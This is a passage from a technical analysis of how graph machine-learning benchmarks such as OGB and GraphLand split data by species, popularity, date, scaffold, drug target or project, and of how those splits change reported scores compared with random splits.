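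The statistics do not include the number of edges between species, and seven would be enough to connect all eight. If most of these are homology edges, as seems likely, a test protein may be joined directly to its relatives in the training species, whose functions are known. An ordinary GNN benefits only indirectly, because it receives the neighbours' features but not their labels. UniMP, a later model with one of the higher scores on this dataset, takes known labels as inputs and passes them along the edges. In such a model, labels from the training species can reach test proteins, which would make the species split easier than one that removed the edges between species.

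Even without those edges, the species would share much of their biology. Most protein families are older than the species that carry them, so a test protein usually has relatives in the training set, often with the same function. The species split removes the labels of one organism's copy and keeps those of the others. This is a fair imitation of how biologists transfer knowledge between organisms, but a poor test of whether a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of protein. A split by sequence or structural similarity would also keep related proteins out of both the training and test sets at once.

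Another weakness is the small number of held-out species. GraphSAGE's score fell by 4.5 points between the training and validation species and by 10.2 between the training and test species, so the size of the loss depends heavily on which species is held out. The published standard deviation of 0.20 for the test score covers only variation between training runs, not between species. Testing on each of the eight species in turn would give eight estimates to compare.

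### A test score near 88

*LC-PLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the test scores of later models on ogbn-proteins. It labels the column "accuracy", but the values for node2vec and the GCN are the ROC-AUC scores that Hu and colleagues reported. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists the validation scores in *Multi-label Node Classification on ogbn-proteins (val)*. Together, the two sources show how performance on the two sets of held-out species has changed over time. The GCN and GraphSAGE test scores below are from OGB itself.

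| Model | Validation | Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.21 | 72.51 | 6.70 |
| GraphSAGE | 83.34 | 77.68 | 5.66 |
| DeeperGCN | 89.71 | 85.80 | 3.91 |
| UniMP | 91.75 | 86.42 | 5.33 |
| GIPA | 91.87 | 87.00 | 4.87 |

GIPA, a GNN that learns how much attention to give each neighbour, comes within a point of the 87.83 that GraphSAGE reached under the random split in 2020. The best model in Wang and colleagues' experiments scored higher, at 89.25. These results don't establish that the species gap has closed, because they compare different models.

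But 87.83 is the score of a 2020 GraphSAGE, and a stronger model would presumably do better under a random split as well. Neither listing includes a random-split score for GIPA, so its split difference is unknown. It would be ten points if GIPA scored 97 under a random split, and one point if it scored 88. GIPA's validation score is 91.87, on species it was not trained on. A model rarely does worse on its training data than on held-out species, so GIPA's training score is probably at least that high, which would make its train-test gap about five points or more.

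The extra points also come partly from data that the 2020 baselines did not have. Wang and colleagues' LC-PLM is a protein language model, a neural network trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They first trained it on UniRef50, a collection of 62.8 million sequences spanning known proteins. They then took random walks of five proteins through the ogbn-proteins graph, joined each walk's sequences into one text with markers for nodes and edges, and trained the model on 20 billion more amino-acid tokens. GIPA used the resulting model, LC-PLM-G, for its node features.

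None of this used function labels, so it does not break OGB's rules for the split. But the graph includes the test species, and the walks appear to have covered the whole graph. The model had therefore probably processed the test proteins' sequences and learned which of those proteins are associated before it was tested on them. Using unlabelled data in advance is a reasonable strategy when such data exist, and perhaps the best one, but the result then does not measure how well the model would perform on an organism nobody has studied.

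The sequences contribute less than the GNN does. Adding LC-PLM-G's features raised the test score from 87.00 to 89.25 for GIPA, from 72.51 to 76.68 for the GCN, and from 74.43 to 76.79 for GraphSAGE. Hu and colleagues got 77.68 from GraphSAGE without any sequences, which suggests that these scores depend considerably on tuning. The second training stage, in which the model learns from the graph, accounts for very little of the gain. With the first-stage model's features, the GCN scored 76.43 and GraphSAGE 76.62, so the second stage added about a quarter of a point or less. Using ESM-2, an older protein language model, with the same second stage and GIPA gave 89.20, which is indistinguishable from 89.25 given the variation between runs.

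A more ordinary concern is that researchers reuse the same test set. OGB's data loader returns the labels of all proteins, including those of the test species, so researchers can score as many variants as they like. If the test set is a single species, choices that happen to suit that species will accumulate even when everyone sets hyperparameters on the validation set, because a method that does badly on the test set is less likely to be published. How much this has inflated the scores is unknown, but researchers could find out by testing the published methods on a new species.

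### A model pretrained on graphs without proteins

*Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data*, posted in April 2026, took the opposite approach to LC-PLM and pretrained its model without any biological data. The model learned from nine graphs of citations, co-authorship, co-purchased products and Wikipedia links, using descriptions of each node's position, such as its number of connections and the size of its community. The hope is that a well-connected protein and a well-connected paper play similar roles in their networks, so that what a model learns about one helps with the other.

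On ogbn-proteins, the frozen model scored 71.0 with a simple classifier fitted on labelled proteins from the training species, although the paper calls this result "zero-shot". With all its weights fine-tuned, the model scored 77.5, which the paper presents as a gain of 12.9 points over its best conventional GNN baseline, a GIN with 64.6. The paper's GCN and GraphSAGE baselines scored 56.5 and 50.9, far below OGB's 2020 scores of 72.51 and 77.68, and its graph attention network scored 47.0, below chance. The paper used the same settings for every baseline on all four of its datasets, without tuning them for each. The fine-tuned model is level with OGB's GraphSAGE and about ten points behind GIPA.

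The claim that the test proteins come from contexts the model has never seen also needs qualifying. Before evaluation, the method adjusts an input layer for 5,000 steps on the connections of the target graph, which include the test species' network. This step uses no labels.

One of its results is odd and deserves a follow-up. A classifier fitted on 20 positive and 20 negative proteins per function scored 73.8 on the test species, while the frozen model scored 71.0 with the full training set. More labels from the training species should not hurt if those labels mean the same thing in every species. With more data, the classifier may start to use cues that hold only in the training species. The difference could also be due to chance, since all the experiments used a single random seed, or to how the two classifiers were fitted.

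### ogbg-ppa: recognising a branch of life

The graphs in ogbg-ppa come from 1,581 species, far more than the eight in ogbn-proteins. For each species, Hu and colleagues picked 100 proteins at random and extracted the network within two steps of each. They then removed the central protein and trimmed the result to fewer than 300 nodes, which gave 158,100 graphs with an average of 243 proteins and 2,266 edges. Each edge has seven association scores, and the nodes have no features. The model has to predict which of 37 taxonomic groups each graph comes from. Open Graph Benchmark's *Graph Property Prediction* page lists mammals, bacterial families and archaeans as examples of these groups.

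The split again assigns each species to a single set, with 49% of the graphs for training, 29% for validation and 22% for testing. At 100 graphs per species, that is roughly 775, 458 and 348 species. Every held-out species belongs to one of the 37 groups that also appear in training. Unlike in ogbn-proteins, the test graphs are absent during training.

The best of the 2020 baselines was a GIN with a virtual node, an extra node connected to all the others so that information can cross the graph in two steps. Under the species split, it correctly classified 98.28% of the training graphs, 66.78% of the validation graphs and 70.37% of the test graphs, a train-test gap of 27.9 points. Under a random split with the same proportions, its test accuracy was 92.91%, 22.5 points higher than under the species split. If the model also fits about 98% of the training graphs under the random split, ordinary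 overfitting accounts for about five points of the 27.9-point gap and the new species account for the rest.

All 100 graphs from a species have the same label, so a model that can recognise the species only needs to have memorised which group it belongs to. Under the random split, about 49 of those graphs are in the training set, which is plenty for learning the species' peculiarities. The graphs also overlap. The 100 graphs of one species contain about 24,300 nodes in total, so each protein in a bacterium with 4,000 proteins appears in about six graphs on average. If a protein in a test graph also appears in five other graphs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them is in the training set. The random split therefore tests the model partly on new combinations of network pieces it was trained on.

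With about 348 test species, the result depends much less on the choice of organism than the ogbn-proteins result does. It still varies with the species chosen. For all four of OGB's baselines, validation accuracy is about 3.3 to 3.6 points below test accuracy, although both sets contain only new species. Accuracy probably depends a good deal on how closely each test species is related to its nearest relative in the training set. A bacterium whose sister species is in the training set is an easier case than one that is the only member of its family, but a single overall accuracy averages both cases together.

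Measured against the 2020 random-split score, later models have closed about half of the gap between the two splits. As of June 2026, the best entry on the Open Graph Benchmark leaderboard is GatedGCN+, submitted in February 2025, with 82.58% on the test species and 78.15% on the validation species. Its test score is 12.2 points above the best 2020 baseline and 10.3 below the 92.91% that the same baseline reached under a random split. Most of the improvement had come by June 2021, when an entry reached 81.40%.

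Much of the gain was possible with existing kinds of model. The GCN scored 68.39% in 2020, and an enlarged version, GCN+, scored 80.77% with 5.5 million weights instead of 0.48 million. As with ogbn-proteins, the leaderboard has no random-split scores for the new entries, so the new models could be better at protein networks in general, with the gap between random-split and species-split scores as large as before.

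Methods designed for distribution shift have done less well than one might hope. Ding and colleagues reported in 2021, from experiments on eight graph datasets, that most algorithms for generalising to new groups failed to help, while strong GNNs combined with data augmentation did better. The leaderboard allows a small comparison of this kind on ogbg-ppa itself, because several models appear with and without FLAG, an augmentation method that adds small, deliberately unhelpful changes to the node features during training:

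| Model | Without FLAG (%) | With FLAG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 68.92 | 69.05 |
| GCN with virtual node | 68.57 | 69.44 |
| GIN with virtual node | 70.37 | 72.45 |
| DeeperGCN | 77.12 | 77.52 |

FLAG helped in all four cases, but by two points at most. Replacing the GIN with DeeperGCN was worth more than eight.

### Training on human proteins and testing on other species

Biologists who predict physical interactions between proteins train on human protein pairs, because human interactions are the best documented, and test on progressively more distant species. Sledzieski, Singh and colleagues did this in 2021 with D-SCRIPT, which predicts from two amino-acid sequences whether the proteins bind. They tested it on mouse, fruit fly, roundworm, yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. An earlier model called PIPR did better than D-SCRIPT in cross-validation on human pairs, but D-SCRIPT did better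 on the other five species. A researcher who had looked only at the human results would have chosen the worse model for those species.

PLM-interact, published in 2025, starts from ESM-2 and trains it on pairs of proteins instead of single ones. It improved on earlier predictors across the same five species, but still scored clearly lower on yeast and *E. coli* than on the three animals. Testing on species at increasing evolutionary distances is more informative than holding out one organism, because it shows how quickly performance declines and roughly where a model stops being useful. However, some of the decline may come from differences in the data, since biologists have mapped protein interactions in yeast and *E. coli* with different methods and thoroughness than in mice.

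## Holding out by popularity, date, molecular structure, drug target or code project

OGB also splits datasets by properties other than species. For six such datasets, Hu and colleagues trained the same type of model on OGB's split and on a random split with the same set sizes. The table gives their 2020 scores. The metric is accuracy for ogbn-products and ogbn-arxiv, Hits@20 for ogbl-ddi, ROC-AUC for ogbg-molhiv, average precision for ogbg-molpcba and F1 for ogbg-code2. The models for the last three datasets include a virtual node.

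| Dataset | Split by | Model | Training | Test | Test, random split | Train-test gap | Split difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products | Sales rank | GraphSAGE | 94.09 | 78.50 | 88.20 | 15.59 | 9.70 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Date | GCN | 78.87 | 71.74 | 73.54 | 7.13 | 1.80 |
| ogbl-ddi | Drug target | GraphSAGE | 72.24 | 53.90 | 80.88 | 18.34 | 26.98 |
| ogbg-molhiv | Scaffold | GIN | 92.73 | 77.07 | 82.73 | 15.66 | 5.66 |
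| ogbg-molpcba | Scaffold | GIN | 46.96 | 27.03 | 34.40 | 19.93 | 7.37 |
| ogbg-code2 | Code project | GCN | 30.94 | 15.95 | 21.64 | 14.99 | 5.69 |

The random split gave the higher test score every time, but the last two columns disagree about how much the split matters. On ogbn-arxiv the train-test gap is four times the split difference, while on ogbl-ddi it is the smaller of the two. Subtracting one from the other shows why, because the test score under the attribute split cancels:

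$$\text{train-test gap} - \text{split difference} = S(f_a, \text{train}_a) - S(f_r, \text{test}_r)$$

The two measures agree only when the training score under the attribute split equals the test score under the random split. These scores were almost identical on ogbn-proteins but differed by 5 to 13 points on the other datasets, for reasons that varied by dataset.

### Popular and unpopular products

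Each node in ogbn-products is a product sold on Amazon, and an edge means that customers bought two products together. The model must predict which of 47 categories a product belongs to. OGB splits the products by sales rank rather than category. The top 8%, about 196,000 products, form the training set, the next 2% the validation set, and the remaining 2.2 million the test set. OGB chose this split because, in practice, people label the most important products by hand first and then use a model to label the rest.

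Hu and colleagues report a train-test gap of about one point for GraphSAGE under the random split, which puts its training accuracy at about 89.2%. Under the sales-rank split, its training accuracy was 94.09% and its test accuracy 78.50%, a gap of 15.6 points. Of that gap, 9.7 points are the difference in test accuracy between the two splits, about 1 point is ordinary overfitting, and about 4.9 points arise because the model fits popular products better than a random sample. Popular products may have more purchase links to learn from, or they may be more alike. GraphSAGE also scored 92.24% on the validation products, whose labels it was not trained on, so memorisation does not explain the better fit. That score is four points above the random split's test score, so anyone who looked only at validation accuracy would not have expected the drop on the test products.

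At least 8.4 of the 9.7 points come from which products had labels during training, rather than from unpopular products being harder to classify. The test set contains 90% of all products under either split, and popular products (the top 10%) make up only about a tenth of the random test set. Even if the random-split model classified every popular product correctly, it must have classified at least 86.9% of the others correctly to average 88.20%. That is 8.4 points more than the sales-rank model achieved on such products.

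A shop that can afford to label 8% of its catalogue should label a random sample instead of the bestsellers if it cares equally about every product. Random labels also reach more of the network. When a random 8% of products have labels, a product with 50 connections has a 98% chance of having at least one labelled neighbour.

Differences in edges do not fully explain the gap. An MLP that used only the product descriptions fell from 75.54% on the validation set to 61.06% on the test set, a loss of 14.5 points, compared with 13.7 for GraphSAGE. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the distribution of nodes, and the MLP result suggests that the descriptions or the mix of categories changes with popularity.

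Holding out whole categories would require a different task. A classifier with 47 possible outputs can't learn to use one it has no examples of, so testing it on an unseen category would measure nothing useful. One alternative is to predict something other than the category. Ben-David and colleagues did this with the sentiment of product reviews, and their models lost accuracy on new product types. Another alternative is to train on one set of categories and test on another, supplying a few labelled examples of each new category at test time, as few-shot benchmarks built on Amazon clothing and electronics networks do. Models on these benchmarks usually choose among only five or ten new categories at a time, so their accuracy is weak evidence about the 47-way task and can't replace a comparison of splits on ogbn-products.

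### Publication dates

The nodes of ogbn-arxiv are 169,343 computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv, connected by citations, and the task is to predict which of 40 subject areas each paper belongs to. Models train on papers published up to 2017, with papers from 2018 used for validation and those from 2019 onwards for testing. This split imitates using a model to help moderators classify new submissions.

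Under the date split, the GCN's accuracy was 7.1 points lower on test papers than on training papers, but its test accuracy was only 1.8 points higher under the random split. The rest of the gap is probably ordinary overfitting. If the GCN also reached about 79% on its training papers under the random split, it had a 5.3-point gap there without any change of date. GraphSAGE's results also suggest overfitting. Its accuracy was 82.35% on training papers and 71.49% on test papers, a gap of 10.9 points. That is nearly four points more than the GCN's gap, although the two models classified new papers almost equally well.

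Another citation dataset shows how little the gap can have to do with the split. In ogbn-mag, the model predicts the journal or conference of a paper from a network of papers, authors, institutions and topics, again with a split at 2018 and 2019. Hu and colleagues did not publish a random-split score for it, but they tested eight models on the same date split:

| Model | Training (%) | Test (%) | Train-test gap |
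|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, citations only | 29.71 | 30.43 | −0.72 |
| R-GCN | 75.87 | 39.77 | 36.10 |
| R-GCN trained with Cluster-GCN | 79.65 | 37.32 | 42.33 |
| R-GCN trained with GraphSAINT | 79.64 | 47.51 | 32.13 |

R-GCN is a GCN with separate weights for each type of edge, and Cluster-GCN and GraphSAINT are ways of training on pieces of a graph. With the dates fixed, the gap in accuracy between training papers and new papers ranges across models from slightly below zero to 42 points. The GCN has no gap because it fits its training papers badly. The model that does best on new papers has a gap of 32 points.

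Models can perform worse on later data partly because their inputs are out of date, and newer inputs can recover that part of the loss without retraining. The ogbl-collab task is to predict which researchers will publish together in 2019 from collaborations up to 2017. GraphSAGE ranked 48.10% of the true pairs among the top 50. When Hu and colleagues gave the trained model the 2018 collaborations as edges at test time, its score rose to 54.63%. The GCN gained less, from 44.75% to 47.14%.

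The test papers in ogbn-arxiv follow soon after the training papers, so its small split difference doesn't show that dates matter little in general. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on arXiv papers from 2010 or earlier and tested them on papers from 2017 or later. The smallest drop for any model was 9.6 points, relative to held-out papers from the earlier period. This is an OOD drop rather than a split difference, so it is only loosely comparable with the 1.8 for ogbn-arxiv, but the longer interval is the obvious reason it is larger.

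### Later scores on ogbn-products and ogbn-arxiv

By 2023, the best leaderboard entries had reached about 87% on ogbn-products and 78% on ogbn-arxiv. The products score is within about a point of GraphSAGE's random-split score from 2020, and the arxiv score is more than four points above the GCN's. As with the protein datasets, the leaderboards contain no random-split scores for the newer models, so the gap between their scores on the two kinds of split is unknown.

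Much of the progress came from better text features. ogbn-arxiv originally represents each paper by 128 numbers, an average over the words in its title and abstract, but Open Graph Benchmark also lets users look up the text itself. Later entries processed that text with language models, and some also used explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote about each paper. GPT-3.5's training data extended to 2021, well into the period that the split treats as the future, so the date split no longer keeps all knowledge of the test years out of the models in these entries.

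### Drug targets and code projects

In ogbl-ddi, the nodes are 4,267 approved or experimental drugs, and an edge means that two drugs taken together have a considerably different effect than expected from each alone. OGB splits the edges by the proteins that the drugs bind to. The test drugs mostly bind to different proteins from the training drugs and so work in different ways. A useful model must predict interactions for such drugs, since chemists can often guess the interactions of a drug that closely resembles a known one.

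This dataset has by far the largest split difference, at 27.0 points. The network is dense, with about 1.3 million edges among 9.1 million possible pairs. Holding out a random tenth of the edges leaves nearly every drug with hundreds of training edges, and a model can infer a missing interaction from drugs with similar lists of partners. The drugs also have no features, so the model must learn each drug's representation entirely from its training edges. Under the target split, the test drugs probably have fewer informative edges.

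The training score under the target split (72.24) is lower than the test score under the random split (80.88), which is harder to explain. One likely factor is that Hu and colleagues report the training score from the point at which the validation score was highest. If the validation edges are unlike the training edges, that point may come before the model has finished fitting the training data. The low training score then shrinks the gap between training and test scores to 18.3 points, even though the split has made the task much harder.

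A model can also have a small gap on ogbl-ddi and still perform poorly. Node2vec had the smallest gap of the four baselines, at 14.6 points, but found only 23.26% of the test edges, compared with 53.90% for GraphSAGE. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation for GraphSAGE of 4.7 points on the target split and 2.4 on the random one, but this variation is much too small to explain the difference between the splits.

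The ogbg-code2 dataset is split by GitHub project, which stops a model from benefiting by memorising the naming conventions and coding styles of the test projects. Each of its 452,741 graphs is the syntax tree of one Python method, with the name removed, and the model must predict the words in the name, such as "run" and "model". OGB keeps all of a project's methods in the same set because developers would train such a tool on popular public projects and then use it on their own code. The 13,587 projects contribute an average of 33 methods each, so a random split with 90% for training would put about 30 methods from an average project in the training set. The F1 score fell by about a quarter, from 21.64 under a random split to 15.95 under the project split.

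### Which measure supports a claim about the split

A claim that a random split overstates performance needs support from the split difference, which compares two rules for assigning items. The train-test gap comes from a single split and depends on how closely the model fits its training data. On the same ogbn-mag split, it ranges from zero to 42 points across models. The gap is useful for diagnosing a particular model, but a 15-point gap on ogbg-code2 doesn't by itself establish that testing on new projects lowers performance, because a random split might have had a gap just as large.

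The gap can also shrink with little improvement in the test score. On ogbn-products, replacing full-graph training with GraphSAINT cut the gap from 15.6 to 13.6 points, but the test score rose by only 0.6 points. Most of the reduction came from a lower training score.

The split difference still compares scores from two different test sets, which is a more serious weakness when the test set is a smaller share of the data. On average, the share of the random test set that also belongs to the attribute test set equals the share of all items used for testing. This is 90% for ogbn-products, which is why the limit of 8.4 points was possible there, 28% for ogbn-arxiv, 10% for the drug and molecule datasets, and 5% for ogbg-code2. In the datasets other than ogbn-products, unusually hard test items could account for part of the difference. A control like the mixed training sets in *WILDS* would show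 whether they do, but Hu and colleagues did not publish one.

### How a scaffold split groups molecules

The molecule datasets use a scaffold split, which is common in computational chemistry. A molecule's scaffold, as Bemis and Murcko defined it, consists of its rings and the chains of atoms that connect them, without the side chains. Software groups molecules with identical scaffolds and assigns each whole group to training, validation or test. Chemists often want predictions for compounds with new scaffolds, but a random split would test the model mostly on molecules whose scaffolds also appear in the training set.

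Aspirin, ibuprofen, paracetamol and benzoic acid have different side chains, but the only ring in each is a benzene ring, so they share a scaffold and go into the same set. Nicotinic acid (vitamin B3) differs from benzoic acid only in having nitrogen in place of one carbon atom in the ring, but that gives it a different scaffold. The split can therefore put these two very similar molecules in different sets.

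Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín (2026), in *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery*, cite evidence that scaffold splits overestimate performance in virtual screening (the search for promising compounds by computer) because nearly identical scaffolds can occur in both training and test data. They also use a maxmin split, which repeatedly picks test molecules to keep the smallest distance to any other molecule as large as possible. These distances depend on the whole structure, so a single-atom difference in a ring affects this split less than it affects a scaffold split.

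Scaffold splits also differ in how they distribute the groups. The usual procedure places the largest groups in the training set first, which leaves rare scaffolds for testing. Hu and colleagues complain that implementations vary too much between papers for the results to be comparable, and they standardised on the version with the most diverse test molecules.

A new scaffold does not always mean a lower score, even within one split. On ogbg-molhiv, with 41,127 molecules, the GIN scored 84.79% on the validation molecules and 77.07% on the test molecules. Both sets contain only scaffolds absent from training, but the validation score is about two points above the GIN's 82.73% on the random test set. On the larger ogbg-molpcba, with 437,929 molecules and 128 properties to predict, validation and test scores were within a point of each other, and both were well below the random-split score.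 The gap between random-split and scaffold-split scores on a small dataset may therefore depend heavily on which scaffolds end up in the test set.

### Scaffold and random splits in 2026

Two papers from 2026 compare the splits on more datasets and models. Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Label Alignment*, trained a GCN on six molecular datasets under OGB's official scaffold split and under a random split with the same training and test set sizes. They also fitted logistic regression and a support vector machine to each molecule's average atom features. These two classifiers have no information about which atoms bond to which, so they show how much of the drop in score under the scaffold split occurs without graph learning. The scores are ROC-AUC in percent, and those for the atom averages are means over the two classifiers.

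| Dataset | Property | GCN, scaffold | GCN, random | Split difference, GCN | Split difference, atom averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | Inhibits an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease | 78 | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Tox21 | Toxicity in laboratory tests | 76 | 72 | −4 | 0 |
| ogbg-molhiv | Inhibits HIV replication | 62 | 69 | 7 | 3 |
| BBBP | Crosses the blood–brain barrier | 65 | 93 | 28 | 19 |
| ClinTox | Toxicity in clinical trials | 61 | 75 | 14 | 13 |
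| SIDER | Side effects | 57 | 61 | 4 | 8 |

The GCN did worse under the scaffold split on five of the six datasets. On BBBP and ClinTox, the scores of the classifiers that ignore bonds fell by most or nearly all of the GCN's drop. On these two datasets, the scaffold split seems to change something as basic as which atoms the molecules contain or how those atoms relate to the label, so a better way of processing the graph might not help much.

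Akula and colleagues rightly urge caution about these results. Each GCN score comes from a single run without tuning, and for datasets with several properties they used only the first. On ogbg-molhiv and ClinTox, the GCN assigned practically every molecule to the more common class under both splits, so only its ranking of the molecules is informative. The smaller datasets have just 143 to 204 test molecules. With 150 molecules, half of them positive, an ROC-AUC of 80% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance could easily explain the three-point difference on BACE but not the 28-point difference on BBBP.

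The exception, Tox21, looks like an accident of the single run or of the choice of property. In 2020, Hu and colleagues had found that the GIN scored 8.5 points lower on the same dataset under the scaffold split (77.57%) than under the random split (86.03%). Guo and colleagues compared ten models on Tox21 over five runs each, and all ten did worse under the scaffold split, by 5.4 to 7.5 points.

Guo and colleagues also tested the ten models on BACE, where the losses were much larger and more varied:

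| Model | Random split | Scaffold split | Split difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 66.7 | 56.9 | 9.7 |
| GCN | 64.5 | 52.1 | 12.3 |
| OFA | 84.0 | 66.6 | 17.3 |
| GIT | 82.8 | 65.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaGA | 79.0 | 56.0 | 23.0 |
| BGRL | 85.3 | 61.7 | 23.6 |

BGRL learns from unlabelled graphs before it is fitted to a task. OFA, GIT and LLaGA are graph foundation models, designed for many kinds of graph. BGRL had the highest random-split score, but OFA scored nearly five points higher than BGRL on new scaffolds. Choosing the model with the smallest difference between splits would be worse still. That model was GraphSAGE, which had a low random-split score to begin with and scored almost ten points below OFA on new scaffolds. The way to choose between models is to compare their scores on the test that resembles the intended use, because a split difference is evidence about the split.

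Pretraining raised some models' scores on both splits but did not reduce the drop between the two. On BACE, the five foundation models in the comparison lost between 11.7 and 23.0 points, and the three ordinary GNNs lost between 9.7 and 14.7.

The size of the loss also depends on experimental details unrelated to scaffolds. On BACE, the GCN lost 12.3 points in Guo and colleagues' experiment and 3 in Akula and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues replaced the usual atom features with embeddings of text descriptions so that all their models could share one input format. Their GCN scored only 64.5% even under the random split, compared with 81% for Akula and colleagues' GCN, so neither loss measures only the effect of new scaffolds.

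Many papers on new molecular models do not allow such a comparison. Suárez-Barro and colleagues list how 17 published models were originally evaluated: seven on scaffold splits only, six on random splits only and four on both. They then tested about 20 models under random, scaffold, maxmin and date-based splits. KPGT, which adds chemical knowledge to each molecular graph, came first in 17 of 28 combinations of metric and split. Each split had seven metrics, so KPGT therefore led on at least one metric in at least three of the four kinds of split. The choice of split does not always change which model ranks first, even where it changes the scores.

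Suárez-Barro and colleagues' validation sets are more debatable. For the scaffold and maxmin splits, they drew validation molecules at random from the training data, because a validation set of unusual molecules could bias the choice of model towards that set. The ogbg-molhiv results support this concern, since scores on the held-out validation scaffolds were a poor guide to scores on the test scaffolds. But a random validation set favours models that exploit cues specific to the training scaffolds, just as it would for species. Using several validation sets, each with different held-out scaffolds, would still penalise such cues without relying on one unusual set.

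## Training on the past and testing on the future in industrial networks

A GCN scored only 1.8 points lower on the date split of ogbn-arxiv than on a random split, but citation networks may be unusually stable. Bazhenov and colleagues built GraphLand from 14 datasets that are closer to commercial uses, such as detecting fraudulent websites, predicting clothing prices and estimating how many views a streamer will get. Eight come from services of the technology company Yandex and six from public sources, such as purchase records from the clothing company H&M. The graphs have between 11,758 and 2.9 million nodes, and the node features are mostly numbers and categories that a company would keep in a table.

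Ten of the datasets have a time-based split. The half of the nodes that appeared first form the training set, the next quarter the validation set and the last quarter the test set. (Two of the other four are road networks, which barely change, and two lack the necessary dates.) Each of the ten also has a random split with the same proportions, and an inductive version of the time-based split. Three scores for the same type of model then separate the effect of time from the effect of not having the test nodes during training:

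$$S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{inductive}} = \underbrace{S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{time}}}_{\text{time}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{time}} - S_{\text{inductive}}}_{\text{unseen nodes}}$$

Hu and colleagues compared random and time-based splits of equal proportions in the transductive setting, but only for one network, ogbn-arxiv. Bazhenov and colleagues later made the same kind of comparison, believing they were the first to do so.

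The table gives accuracy for hm-categories (21 kinds of H&M product) and pokec-regions (the home regions of a social network's users), and R² for twitch-views. R² is the share of the variance in the test labels that the predictions explain, so predicting the test average for every node gives 0%. GAT is the graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Dataset and model | Random | Time-based | Time-based, inductive | Lost to time | Lost to unseen nodes |
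|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hm-categories, GCN | 73.38 | 56.91 | 47.05 | 16.47 | 9.86 |
| hm-categories, GAT | 79.19 | 61.28 | 59.34 | 17.91 | 1.94 |
| pokec-regions, GraphSAGE | 40.76 | 16.60 | 8.04 | 24.16 | 8.56 |
| twitch-views, GCN | 77.12 | 68.17 | 63.58 | 8.95 | 4.59 |

The shift in time lowered scores more than unseen nodes did in all four rows. For GAT, this was true on eight of the ten datasets. The drop from unseen nodes also depends heavily on the model. On hm-categories, it was about 10 points for the GCN and 11.5 for GraphSAGE, but only 2 to 4 points for GAT and for GT, a graph transformer that also applies attention to a node's neighbours. The average product in that dataset has 461 connections, so adding the later products changes the neighbourhoods a great deal. Models with attention can give the new neighbours less weight, which may be why their scores fell less.

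The accuracy lost under the temporal split on hm-categories seems to have little to do with edges. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, used only each product's own features, and its accuracy still fell from 47.28% to 32.08%, almost as much as the GCN's. On pokec-regions, LightGBM reached only 5.10% even under the random split, compared with 3.77% for always guessing the most common region. Nearly all of GraphSAGE's accuracy there comes from the friendship network, and it lost more than half of that accuracy on newer users.

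### Where later nodes were easier to predict

Bazhenov and colleagues describe the time-based splits as harder for all models, except on avazu-ctr. In this dataset, nodes are devices, edges connect devices that often visit the same websites, and the label is how often a device's user clicks on advertisements. GraphSAGE's R² was 35.20% under the random split and 38.38% under the time-based one. All six models that used the graph scored higher under the time-based split, by 2.5 to 3.9 points, while all four that ignored it scored lower, by 3.4 to 7.7 points.

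Their summary leaves out a second exception, artnet-views, where the task is to predict how many views an artist gets on a social network. LightGBM improved from 36.38% to 42.87%, and the other three models without graph information improved by similar amounts. The six models with graph information all got worse.

A random split would therefore lead a company to underestimate the graph's value on avazu-ctr and overestimate it on artnet-views. On avazu-ctr, GraphSAGE's lead over LightGBM was 5.6 points under the random split and 12.2 under the time-based one. On artnet-views, the GCN's lead over LightGBM shrank from 24.6 points under the random split to 11.6 under the time-based one.

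R² scores from different test sets need some care, because both the average and the variance of the labels can change. If a model predicts the training average $c$ for every node, and the test labels have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2}{\sigma^2} = -\frac{(\mu-c)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The constant predictor's R² on the time-based test sets is 0% for avazu-ctr, −9.32% for artnet-views and −22.31% for twitch-views. If its constant is the training average, the average label moved between training and test by about 0.3 standard deviations on artnet-views and 0.5 on twitch-views, but not at all on avazu-ctr. A change in label variance doesn't explain the avazu-ctr result either, because it would move every model's R² in the same direction if the errors stayed the same size.

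On twitch-views, the shift in the average may explain almost all of LightGBM's drop from 13.37% to −9.60%. LightGBM beat the constant predictor by 13.4 points under the random split and by 12.7 under the time-based one. Its four input features were about as useful under both splits, but its predictions were probably too high or too low overall under the time-based split. A small sample of recent labels could correct such an error without retraining the model.

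### Three tests with three different winners

The clearest change in ranking is on tolokers-2, a network of workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka. Edges connect workers who have done the same task, and the model must predict which workers a project has banned. LightGBM-NFA is LightGBM with extra inputs that summarise neighbours' features, including the mean, maximum and minimum of each numerical feature. The scores are average precision in percent, with the standard deviation over ten training runs.

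| Model | Random | Time-based | Time-based, inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 63.76 ± 1.30 | 38.59 ± 6.19 | 24.53 ± 9.55 |
| LightGBM-NFA | 62.19 ± 0.35 | 31.81 ± 7.51 | 45.45 ± 0.82 |
| GCN | 60.49 ± 0.86 | 46.72 ± 1.19 | 32.43 ± 8.03 |
| GT | 60.32 ± 1.21 | 34.15 ± 4.81 | 22.89 ± 10.40 |
| GraphSAGE | 58.42 ± 0.92 | 17.05 ± 7.65 | 30.86 ± 9.48 |
| Constant | 21.82 | 8.61 | 8.61 |

GAT scores highest under the random split, the GCN under the time-based split, and LightGBM-NFA in the inductive version. The GCN's 8-point lead over GAT on newer workers is about four standard errors, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain it. But the results come from only one cut-off date and a test set of about 2,940 workers, of whom roughly 250 were banned, so a different date might produce a different winner.

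The spread between runs also matters to anyone who trains a single model and then uses it. GAT's scores vary little between runs under the random split, but under the time-based split a run could easily score 32 or 45, and the ten runs of GraphSAGE varied even more.

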